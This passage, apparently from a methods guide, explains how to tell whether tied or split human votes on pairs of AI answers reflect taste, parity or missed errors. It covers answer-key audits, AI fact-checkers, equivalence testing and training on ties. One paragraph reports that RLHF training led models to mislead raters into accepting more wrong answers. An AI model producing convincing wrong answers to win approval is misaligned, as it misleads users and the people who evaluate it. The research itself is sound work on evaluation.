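The evaluator sorts the pairs into three groups: both responses right, one right, and both wrong. When both are right, a tie is legitimate as far as correctness goes, although one response may be clearer or more useful. When only one is right, a tie or a vote for the wrong response usually means the rater missed the error. When both are wrong, a tie doesn't show whether the rater noticed the errors. A "both are bad" button like Chatbot Arena's helps because raters who press it for two wrong answers have noticed a problem. If they press it for two right answers, they have raised a false alarm.

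Strong models produce few pairs with exactly one right answer. If each model is right on 90% of prompts and their errors are independent, 18% of pairs have one right answer, so the evaluator needs about 560 prompts to get 100 such pairs. Models often fail on the same hard prompts, so the evaluator will need more prompts than that. The evaluator can save raters' time by checking the answers first, then showing raters all the pairs with one right answer and a sample of the others.

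The sample should still include plenty of right answers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, point out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer judges 90% of them correctly without detecting any errors. They therefore give right and wrong answers equal weight when measuring how well people judge a model's answers.

### A worked example

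Suppose raters cast one vote on each of 400 pairs.

| Group | Pairs | Ties | Votes for a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| One right | 100 | 24 | 58 for the right response, 18 for the wrong one |
| Both wrong | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Raters voted for a tie 144 times, or in 36% of all votes. In 24 of those ties, or one in six, they rated a wrong answer equal to a correct one.

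Some of the 58 votes for the right response were luck. If raters who miss the error choose either response equally often, about 18 of the 58 chose the right one by chance, matching the 18 who chose the wrong one. That leaves 40 raters who noticed the error, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 55. The other 60 missed it, although only 42 of them voted for a tie or the wrong response. The estimate of 40 is too low if the wrong responses are usually longer or more polished and raters like that, so the evaluator should compare the style of right and wrong responses.

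Some raters may notice an error and still vote for the wrong response because it explains more. As in the test for taste, showing raters the correct answer reveals how common this is. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) showed annotators the reference answer beside two anonymous responses and told them to judge mainly on correctness, letting them consider length or fluency only when the responses were otherwise tied. To learn what raters themselves value, an evaluator would leave out that instruction.

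The evaluator should also check the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a low-effort method, which flags every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. The paper tested language models on statistics exams, and a review of the flagged questions found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. The method can't find a wrong key that most models agree with.

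Answer keys written by AI need even more care. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 items from the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Two LLM judges had agreed on every label, but about half of the 20 labels were wrong. The audit chose these items because they looked suspicious, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But a few wrong labels can still distort the result. If 10 of the 100 pairs in the example had two right answers, the 40 raters who noticed an error would be 40 out of 90, or 44%, instead of 40%.

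### How accurately people judge AI answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an early study with an answer key, gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and 10 student programmers ten minutes to judge a program. The readers were wrong about 41–43% of the answers and the programmers about 31% of the programs. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are expected to approve of, and the error rates rose to 48–59% for reading and 46% for programming. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41–47% to 65–70% in reading and from 30% to 48% in programming. The models were small and are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

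More recent studies separate raters who can work out the answer from those who can't. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Those who saw only the answer were right 53.8% of the time, barely above chance, and accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers. Participants who said beforehand that they knew the solution immediately were right 80.0% of the time, compared with about 47% for everyone else. An evaluator can ask raters before each pair whether they know the solution immediately, and calculate a separate detection rate for the pairs where they say they do.

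Other groups in the study also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation, and their accuracy was between 56.2% and 60.4%. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as d′, was about 0.54 with an explanation that gave arguments on both sides, 0.57 with the model's full reasoning, and 0.16 with the answer alone. These figures don't clearly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really improved this ability. The full reasoning improved it about as much, but it also made people more willing to accept any answer. With about 200 judgements per group, even the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% could be due to chance.

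People do much better when they can solve the problem themselves. Zhu and colleagues showed AI answers to competition problems to 19 undergraduates, who had passed a mathematics and reading test. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the final answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. That difference is too small to mean much in such a small sample.

Raters make many mistakes even when they can search the web. In Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), 475 online workers checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, at about 25 sentences an hour. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes from an average of 5.5 workers were right 80.6% of the time. Majority votes would have been right about 90% of the time if the workers' mistakes had been independent, so the workers tended to make the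 same mistakes. In a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice, individual accuracy was 82.7%. A detection rate measured at the start of a long evaluation may therefore be out of date by the end.

More time doesn't always help raters catch errors. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer first and knew that it was usually right. They answered 73–74% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Some said they believed the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it.

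| Study | Material | Working conditions | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, before RLHF | Answers about a long passage | 3 minutes | 57–59% |
| Wen and colleagues, before RLHF | Computer programs | 10 minutes, could run the code | 69% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answers to hard science problems | No explanation shown | 54% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Answers to competition mathematics | No justification shown | 84% |
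| Jain and colleagues, first round | Factual sentences | Web search, about 2.4 minutes | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Answers on law, surgery and Lojban | Web search, about 20 minutes | 73–74% |

These percentages depend on what share of the answers were wrong. A rater who accepted every answer would score 50% in the study by Palod and colleagues and 75% in the one by Recchia and colleagues.

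In all of these studies, people judged one answer at a time. Comparing two answers may be easier, because if their results differ, at least one must be wrong. That gives the rater a reason to check, so the error rates above may overstate how often raters miss errors when comparing two answers.

### Arena's factuality audit

Arena, formerly LMArena, has compared votes with facts on a much larger scale. In July 2026, it introduced a ranking that combines human votes with the accuracy of the models' claims. It labelled over 2 million claims from about 130,000 battles (pairs of answers that visitors voted on) in Text Arena, its general chat service, and 40,000 in Search Arena, where models can search the web.

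Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a factual claim as one that is true according to verifiable information from credible online sources. The audit includes only objective claims that can be verified online, so it would include a statement of the US president's age but not the opinion that he is doing a good job.

Arena found that 87% of the claims in Text Arena and 89% of those in Search Arena were true. Text Arena responses contained five claims on average. If errors fell at random, about half of five-claim responses would contain a false claim, and in about half of the pairs of such responses, only one response would contain errors. False claims probably cluster in certain responses, so the real shares are likely to be different, but such pairs are probably still common.

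Arena scores each battle by comparing the average probability that each response's claims are true. The average weights every claim equally, so a wrong drug dose lowers it as much as a wrong date in an anecdote. If only one response makes checkable claims, Arena records a factual tie when they are true overall and a loss for that response when they are false overall.

Across models, Arena reports only a weak positive correlation between factuality scores and human preference scores. Because this correlation compares models rather than individual votes, it doesn't show whether voters notice errors. Voters may choose the more accurate response whenever they see an error, yet base most of their votes on other qualities. A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but loses votes, which weakens the correlation even though nobody missed an error. Arena also suggests that long responses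 can win votes by seeming comprehensive while introducing false claims.

Arena could separate these explanations by reporting how people voted in battles where only one response contained a false claim. It has the votes and the labels, but its announcement doesn't include that breakdown.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), an earlier analysis of about 7,000 Search Arena battles, found a significant correlation between human preferences and "nugget" scores, which measure how many of the important facts a response includes. This is compatible with the finding above, because a weak correlation can be statistically significant in a sample that large and the two sets of scores measure different things. Voters can often see that one response contains more information, but not whether the information is true.

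### How far to trust AI fact-checkers

Arena's truth labels come from AI agents that search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena then adjusts these probabilities using a set of verified human annotations. Arena says it uses AI partly because models are increasingly better than people at checking facts.

The study by Jain and colleagues partly supports this. Their AI fact-checker, which also searched the web, labeled 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the human majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. On the rest, it was right about 92% of the time. An evaluator can therefore accept the AI's confident labels and send the others to people.

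Even 87.7% accuracy is too low for sorting individual pairs. If two responses contain ten claims in all and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten labels are correct is only 27%. Averaging over thousands of battles reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of consistent ones. For example, if a checker labels 87% of claims true, the real share is 96% if it rejects 10% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones, but 85% if it rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 40% of false ones. Arena's adjustment should correct such errors, but only if the verified claims resemble the rest.

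The kind of mistake a checker makes also affects how ties are sorted. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and five cheaper models that return a verdict with a probability. On finding claims that a source document didn't support, gpt-6-sol and a model called *pplx* both had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on flawed and on sound responses) of 82.7%. But *pplx* missed 31.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 3.2% of sound responses, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%.

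An evaluator using *pplx* would put many pairs with one flawed response in the "both right" group, so ties that hid an error would look legitimate. With gpt-6-sol, many legitimate ties would look like missed errors. The study didn't give the judges search results for checking facts about the world, so Arena's agents may check them better.

AI checkers have particular trouble with hard reasoning. *VeRA* (2026) had a single GPT-5.2 judge assess 195 candidate answers to 58 problems, without an answer key. The judge was right about 73% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have scored 70%, because 137 of them were wrong. It accepted about 25 wrong answers in each run. A debate procedure cut that to three, but still rejected about 21 of the 58 correct answers.

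A checker that finds no error may have missed one. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers confirmed 83.2% of the mistakes it reported, but it found only 60% of the errors they had inserted. Checkers can also miss errors about facts that change over time. In an example from *CLEV* (2025), an LLM judge accepted January 2023 as the date of the latest American football game between the New England Patriots and the Miami Dolphins, although the reference answer was November 2024.

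AI is more dependable when it only has to compare an answer with a verified key. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), an LLM marked answers to data-analysis questions against reference answers. Human annotators who didn't see its marks disagreed with it on 31 of 450 answers. It had passed 22 that they considered wrong and failed 9 that they considered right.

Agreement between several AI checkers is weaker evidence than it appears, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models on detecting synthetic images presented as legal evidence. Correctness on the same images correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. If the same holds for text, a human check adds more evidence than a second AI check.

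Some claims cannot be clearly judged true or false. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) scored 12,681 chatbot claims for truth from 0 to 100 and counted scores above 50 as accurate. Of the 545 claims that scored 50 or below, 284 scored exactly 50. The error rate is 4.3% if those 284 count as errors and 2.1% if they don't. An evaluator should put pairs that depend on such claims in a fourth group, "unclear".

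### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Evaluators usually want to explain ties on open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing an essay. Results on checkable tasks apply there only if raters notice errors about as often in both kinds of task. That may not be true, since even among tasks with an answer key, people's accuracy in the studies above ranged from 54% on hard science problems to 84% on competition mathematics.

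As with planted errors, the detection rate carries over only if the responses are similar in length and polish. Raters need to know the subjects equally well and have the same ballot, time limit and access to search. The errors should also come from similar models. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions, using LLM raters in place of people. The more accurate models tended to give justifications that made correctness harder to judge, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. If people respond the same way, a detection rate measured on an older model will be too high for a newer one.

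Using prompts with checkable answers can bias the estimate in either direction. Raters can often verify these answers by redoing a sum or running a program, so they may catch more errors than they would in an essay. But researchers often choose hard exam questions, on which raters may catch fewer errors than in everyday conversations.

Everyday conversations may also contain few facts to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of 50 and found only 12 responses with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. Most of the other conversations involved recommendations, emotional questions, or general questions about politics or morals. The errors were mostly plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles by real authors. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics,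 kept questioning the model until it made something up. In two other cases, the model wrongly claimed that it could help with a language-learning task, and checking facts about the world would miss this kind of error.

If an evaluator knows nothing about the tasks without an answer key, they can only place the overall detection rate within wide limits. Suppose 40% of the errors in a set of responses are checkable and raters catch 60% of those, or 24% of all errors. Raters could have caught none or all of the errors that aren't checkable, so the overall detection rate is between 24% and 84%.

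Open-ended tasks with a checkable part can narrow this range. A travel plan includes opening hours that are easy to verify, and a letter to a tax office may cite a deadline. If raters catch wrong opening hours in a travel plan as often as in a direct question about a museum, it is more reasonable to apply the rate measured on direct questions to other errors in the plan. If they catch far fewer, the evaluator should use the lower rate. Neither result measures how often raters would notice that the plan is exhausting or that the letter makes a weak argument.

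Errors are also harder to define in open-ended work. *Between the Commits* (2026) studied software written entirely by AI and found errors in about 6% of the checkable facts in the AI's responses. Only 79.4% of the proposals by Anthropic's Claude for designs or fixes counted as accurate, but that figure treats 107 proposals that nobody adopted as failures. Excluding them raises it to 93.4%, close to the accuracy rate for facts. Whether the AI made more mistakes on open-ended tasks therefore depends on whether an unused proposal counts as a mistake. AI and human verdicts on the responses also agreed less often for proposals (93.3%) than for facts (98.2%).

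Correctness is also only part of quality. In one RewardBench 2 item, a user asked for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The response labelled as better mainly explained that Venus isn't frozen, while another gave the real facts and also described the imaginary planet. Both could pass a fact-check, but only the second did what the user wanted. A thorough explanation with a small slip in the last line may also help a student more than a correct answer without any working.

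## Combining the tests on one set of votes

A repeat vote and an expert audit together can separate explanations that neither can separate alone. In an example with invented numbers, two raters judged the same pairs of AI outputs by forced choice and chose opposite winners on 200 of them. The evaluator wants to explain those 200 disagreements.

### Step one: repeat both votes

Both raters judge the 200 pairs again a week later, without seeing their earlier votes. Both keep their choice on 100 pairs, only one changes it on 67, and both change it on 33.

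Two raters with firm, opposing preferences would both keep their choices every time, while two guessers would both keep them a quarter of the time (½ × ½). If s is the share of pairs with stable disagreement, the expected share on which both raters keep their choice is s + 0.25(1 − s). Setting this to 0.50 gives s = (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75, or 33%, which is about 67 pairs. With 200 pairs, sampling error means the true share could be between 24% and 43%.

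The calculation assumes that the two raters either both have a firm preference or both guess. If one has a firm preference and the other guesses, both keep their choices half the time, so they would also do so on 100 of 200 such pairs, without any stable disagreement. The pairs on which both switch help distinguish these cases, because two guessers both switch a quarter of the time, while a rater with a firm preference never switches. The number of stable disagreements is the number of pairs on which both keep their choices, minus those on which only one switches, plus those on which both switch. In the example, that is 100 − 67 + 33 = 66, which supports the first estimate. If only one rater had switched on 80 pairs and both on 20, the result would have been 40.

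### Step two: audit the pairs

Next, two subject experts and a fact-checker examine all 200 pairs and flag those with a decisive difference, which the evaluator defined beforehand as a fault that should change the intended reader's choice. They flag 50 pairs, or 25%.

Auditors make mistakes too. To measure how often, the evaluator mixes in 50 pairs with planted errors and 100 pairs known to be clean. The auditors flag 40 of the planted errors (80%) and 5 of the clean pairs (5%). If d is the true share of pairs with a decisive difference, the expected share of flags is 0.80d + 0.05(1 − d). Setting this equal to the observed share, 0.25, gives d = (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 27%, which is about 53 pairs. About 7 of the 50 flags in the original audit are false alarms, and the auditors missed about 11 real differences. The correction is small because these mistakes nearly cancel.

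*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction, which dates from 1978, to LLM judges. Its confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the share of flags and in the judge's two error rates, and runs from 17% to 37% for this example. The paper also suggests estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten examples of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

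The correction becomes unreliable when the auditors are weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.75 in this example. The formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error in the inputs. The experts in the teaching video study caught 44% of planted errors with 10% false alarms, a J of 0.34. If the auditors had those rates, the same 50 flags would give an estimate that 44% of the pairs have a decisive difference.

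Error rates measured on one kind of material may also be wrong for another. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, an LLM judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher. The same can happen with planted errors. If the auditors catch 80% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones, the corrected share in the example is 36% rather than 27%.

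### Step three: cross the two results

The evaluator now sorts the 200 pairs by both results. Each cell gives the number of pairs observed, the most likely explanation, and an estimate of how many pairs in the whole set it explains.

| | Audit found no decisive difference | Audit found a decisive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters kept their choice | 80 pairs. Taste (about 58 after correction) | 20 pairs. A rater's stable mistake (about 9) |
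| At least one rater switched | 70 pairs. Parity, down to the audit's detection limit (about 89) | 30 pairs. Undetected difference (about 44) |

The corrected numbers come from the same assumptions as before. If firm raters never switch, the 100 pairs in the bottom row are all guesses. The auditors flagged 30% of them. Another 33 pairs are guesses that both raters repeated by chance, so at the same rate about 10 of those should be flagged too. That leaves 10 flags on the 67 pairs with stable disagreement, or 15%. After correcting the 30% and 15% for the audit's mistakes, 44 of the 133 guessed pairs (33%) and 9 of the 67 stable ones (13%) have a decisive difference.

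When both raters keep their choices and the auditors find no fault, the raters probably have different tastes. They may also have read a vague prompt differently, which the tests for taste can check. When both keep their choices but one response is worse, one rater is repeating a mistake. That rater may lack knowledge, misread the guidelines, or like long answers enough to overlook the fault.

When the raters switch although one response is clearly worse, they have missed the difference. When they switch and the auditors find nothing, the responses are probably equal, apart from faults too small for the audit to catch. But the auditors missed a decisive difference in about 7 of the 70 pairs in that cell.

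The estimates describe the whole set better than they describe any single pair. Of the 80 pairs in the taste cell, only about 55 are a matter of taste. In most of the others, both raters guessed and repeated their guesses by chance. The stable-mistake cell is the least reliable. Of its 20 pairs, about 7 are stable mistakes, 9 are undetected differences and 4 are false alarms. An evaluator should ask for a third vote on those 20 pairs before telling a rater that they keep making the same mistake.

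### If an assumption fails

The next table recalculates the four estimates under different assumptions. Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more or less than 200.

| Assumption | Taste | Stable mistake | Undetected difference | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 58 | 9 | 44 | 89 |
| Firm raters repeat their choice only 90% of the time | 77 | 12 | 41 | 69 |
| Guessers remember some votes and repeat 60% of them | 43 | 1 | 52 | 104 |
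| Auditors catch 60% of natural errors, not 80% | 55 | 12 | 61 | 73 |
| Auditors wrongly flag 10% of clean pairs, not 5% | 62 | 5 | 38 | 95 |

If each firm rater keeps their choice only 90% of the time, both do so on 81% of the pairs where they firmly disagree (0.9 × 0.9). Stable disagreement is then (0.50 − 0.25)/(0.81 − 0.25), or 45%, rather than 33%. The estimate for taste rises by 19 pairs, but the estimate for undetected differences barely changes because it depends mostly on how good the auditors are. An evaluator who worries mainly about missed errors should therefore put more resources into calibrating the audit than into repeating votes.

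Accidental votes can also create splits between raters who agree. If both prefer A but one votes for B by mistake, the pair enters the set of 200, and that rater switches to A in the repeat vote. The calculation then treats the pair as a guess. To look for such cases, the evaluator can check whether the two raters agree the second time and ask the one who switched for a third vote.

### Parity needs a stated margin

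*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the entire population. An evaluator can instead show that the difference between two outputs or systems is smaller than a margin, meaning the largest difference that doesn't matter. For a single pair of outputs, the margin is the smallest fault that the auditors reliably catch, which a detection curve shows. For two systems, it could be a win rate between 45% and 55%.

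A non-significant difference doesn't establish parity, as the re-examination of Microsoft's translation system showed. If 20 votes split 12 to 8, for example, the result is far from significant, but the true win rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

The usual alternative is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of five points, one test checks whether the data rule out a win rate of 55% or more, and the other checks whether they rule out 45% or less. If the data rule out both, the systems count as equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

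If the systems are equal and there are no ties, the evaluator needs ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.5/0.05)² votes, or about 860, for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a five-point margin. A ten-point margin requires about 215 votes, and a 2.5-point margin about 3,400. If one system is slightly better, the evaluator needs more votes, because the true difference is closer to the edge of the margin.

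*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar formula for comparing a model with a compressed version that needs less memory. The formula uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, and Singh states that it gives an 80% chance of passing. But when the true difference is zero, the chance is 60%, because the estimate can be either too high or too low to pass. Evaluators who use Singh's tables need about 39% more items to reach 80%. For a two-point margin on a general knowledge test, that means about 3,000 questions instead of the 2,164 that Singh recommends.

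Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance. In 128 of 145 comparisons where the two versions had identical accuracy, they differed in which questions they got right.

The margin should reflect what matters to users. In an example from *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with back pain rate their pain on a 100 mm scale and say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" when their rating changes by 9 mm. An evaluator of AI outputs could similarly ask users whether one output is slightly better than another or equal to it, and set the margin just below the smallest improvement they notice.

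A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of a small model's sound adjustments and GPT-4o mini's on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. This excludes zero, so there is probably a difference, but it is too small to matter by the stated standard.

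Passing an equivalence test also doesn't show that raters could have recorded a difference between the outputs. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), ten professional translators scored Korean translations from English. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others mixed passages from several systems, which broke the consistency of the text. The average scores out of 100 were 86.11 for the single-system documents and 86.93 for the mixed ones, and the difference passed an equivalence test with a margin of three points.

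The researchers then showed three raters matched passages of both kinds and asked which read like the work of one consistent translator. The raters chose the consistent version in 87.3% of trials. People could perceive the difference, but the scoring form had no place to record it because it asked for a score and a list of errors for each segment. A panel that scores two chatbot answers sentence by sentence could likewise give them equivalent scores even if one contradicts itself between paragraphs. Evaluators should include the kind of fault they care about among the planted errors and check that it changes the scores.

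### Which tests to run first

It makes sense to begin with the tests that take the least work, because their results show where the more laborious ones are needed. The table gives estimates of the work for 200 pairs, assuming raters take four minutes per vote and experts 15.

| Test | Extra work | On a small budget |
|---|---|---|
| Test for taste on existing votes | Only analysis, if the evaluator stored who cast each vote | Run it if raters judged 20 or more pairs each |
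| Identical pairs | A few votes per rater | Include a few. With forced choice they reveal only position bias |
| Tasks with a known answer | New votes, but little checking if an answer key exists | Run it if a key exists for similar tasks |
| Repeat pairs | 400 votes, about 27 hours | Skip it if only missed errors matter, or repeat a random quarter |
| Planted errors | Someone has to write the errors and check that each does harm | Use one kind and one size, and skip the detection curve |
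| Expert audit | 100 hours for two experts, plus 75 hours for the 150 calibration pairs | Audit a random sample of about 50 pairs |

Which tests to skip depends on the decision. A developer considering a cheaper model needs to know whether the raters missed errors, so the audit matters most. A developer considering a setting for shorter answers needs to know whether preferences are stable, and can start with the repeat votes and the test for taste. In either case, the small-improvement test is the first to drop, because it shows how raters weigh the responses rather than whether they missed something.

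Auditing 50 pairs instead of 200 widens the interval for decisive differences from 17–37% to about 10–44%. The wider interval still shows whether missed differences are rare or common. The sample should include pairs on which both raters kept their choice, since an audit of only the unstable votes would never find a mistake that raters make consistently.

If there is no money to calibrate the audit, the evaluator can have someone else verify each fault the experts quote. False alarms should then be rare, and the share of flagged pairs is a minimum estimate, because the experts will have missed some faults.

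### What to do with each diagnosis

The diagnosis determines both what to do with the pair and whether it belongs in the training data for a reward model or chatbot.

| Diagnosis | Next step | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Choose between the systems by price or speed | Keep the tie as a label, or drop the pair if the method can't use ties |
| Taste | Offer users a choice, or ask what they need | Keep each rater's vote and model several preferences |
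| Undetected difference | Send the pair to raters with more knowledge, time or tools | Use the verified winner, not the original votes |
| Stable mistake | Correct the guidelines and check the rater's votes on similar pairs | Use the verified winner |
| Unclear | Collect more votes if the pair matters | Drop the pair |

Confusing an undetected difference with a stable mistake is harmless, because the training label is still the winner that the experts verified. Mistaking differing taste for parity does more harm, because a model trained on a "tie" learns to treat the long and the short answer as interchangeable, while half of the users want one and half want the other. The worst mistake is to label an undetected difference as a tie, because this trains the model to treat a wrong answer as equal to a right one.

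### How training methods treat ties and contested pairs

Many developers train chatbots with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO requires a winner for every pair, so a developer has to drop ties or label one response in each as better.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) supports dropping pairs of nearly equal responses. It compared models trained on pairs with different reward gaps, and in most cases the best pairs had one response two standard deviations above the average reward and the other two below. Llama 3 8B had a win rate of only 34.63% on a length-corrected test when trained on pairs whose responses both scored above average and were one standard deviation apart. However, a reward model assigned these scores, so a small gap doesn't show that people would have called the pair a tie.

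The ternary method of Guo and colleagues keeps the tie as a third label and trains the model to give tied responses similar rewards. On Chatbot Arena votes, Mistral-7B predicted the winner of 78.47% of test pairs when 17% of the training pairs were ties, and 76.80% when there were none. On UltraFeedback, adding 20% ties lowered accuracy from 77.20% to 76.40%. On separate knowledge and reasoning tests, Mistral's average stayed around 71% with up to 20% ties and fell to 67.37% with 30%. Ties seem to help in some datasets, but adding more isn't always better.

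A newer approach estimates how reliable each rater is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each pair has one true but unobserved label (A, B or tie). Its algorithm estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate how often each rater is right, and then updates the labels by giving reliable raters more weight, repeating these steps until the estimates settle. It drops pairs labelled as ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree.

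This method raised the share of MultiPref pairs labelled as ties from 12.27% under simple vote counting to 29.03%. With it, Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 35.55% to 38.30% on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, and from 43.70% to 46.60% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Removing the votes that raters were least confident about alone raised the Arena-Hard figure to 45.20%, about half of the gain. The method doesn't always help. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, for example, fell from 78.20% to 77.10%.

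This approach works for careless voting but can go wrong when raters split for other reasons. If most raters miss an error, the algorithm will probably treat their vote as the true label and the few who noticed the error as wrong. It also treats a minority with a stable taste as unreliable. Huang and colleagues say that the inferred label is a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer, but the training still pushes the model toward one answer. The weighting is also mild, since their formula gives an evenly contested pair a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous one 0.88.

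*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) checks labels using the model being trained instead of individual votes. It measures how much the model has come to favour the labelled winner, compared with a frozen copy of itself. A strong lean towards the winner counts as evidence that the label is right, and a strong lean the other way as evidence that it was reversed. A weak lean suggests a tie. The method then reinforces the label, reverses it or discourages a strong preference, in proportion to that evidence.

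Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method beat ordinary DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. A reward model judged most of these comparisons. With 30% of the training pairs replaced by pairs that had equal scores, the method's win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 68.5%. But most of the benefit seems to come from reversing labels. In a test on a smaller model, removing the option to reverse lowered the average win rate from 58.97% to 51.62%, while removing ties lowered it only to 57.56%.

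The method's weights can't be used to identify which pairs are ties. On MultiPref, the average weight on "tie" was 0.081 for pairs with unanimous votes, 0.090 for pairs with diverging votes and 0.100 for pairs that most raters called a tie. These averages are in the right order, but the gaps are tiny. When the researchers reversed only 5% of the labels in another dataset, the weight on "reversed" was 0.265. Some of the original labels were probably wrong too, but the weight still can't serve as an estimate of the error rate. Cho and colleagues warn against reading the weights as an audit of the data, and note that a model and its frozen copy may share errors.

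None of these methods has a separate category for taste. To train on the 58 taste pairs in the example, a developer would need a method that represents several preferences, such as a reward model that predicts a range of scores, or one model for each group of raters. With only two raters, the developer can't tell whether 10% or 50% of users share each preference, so a larger panel should rate those pairs first.
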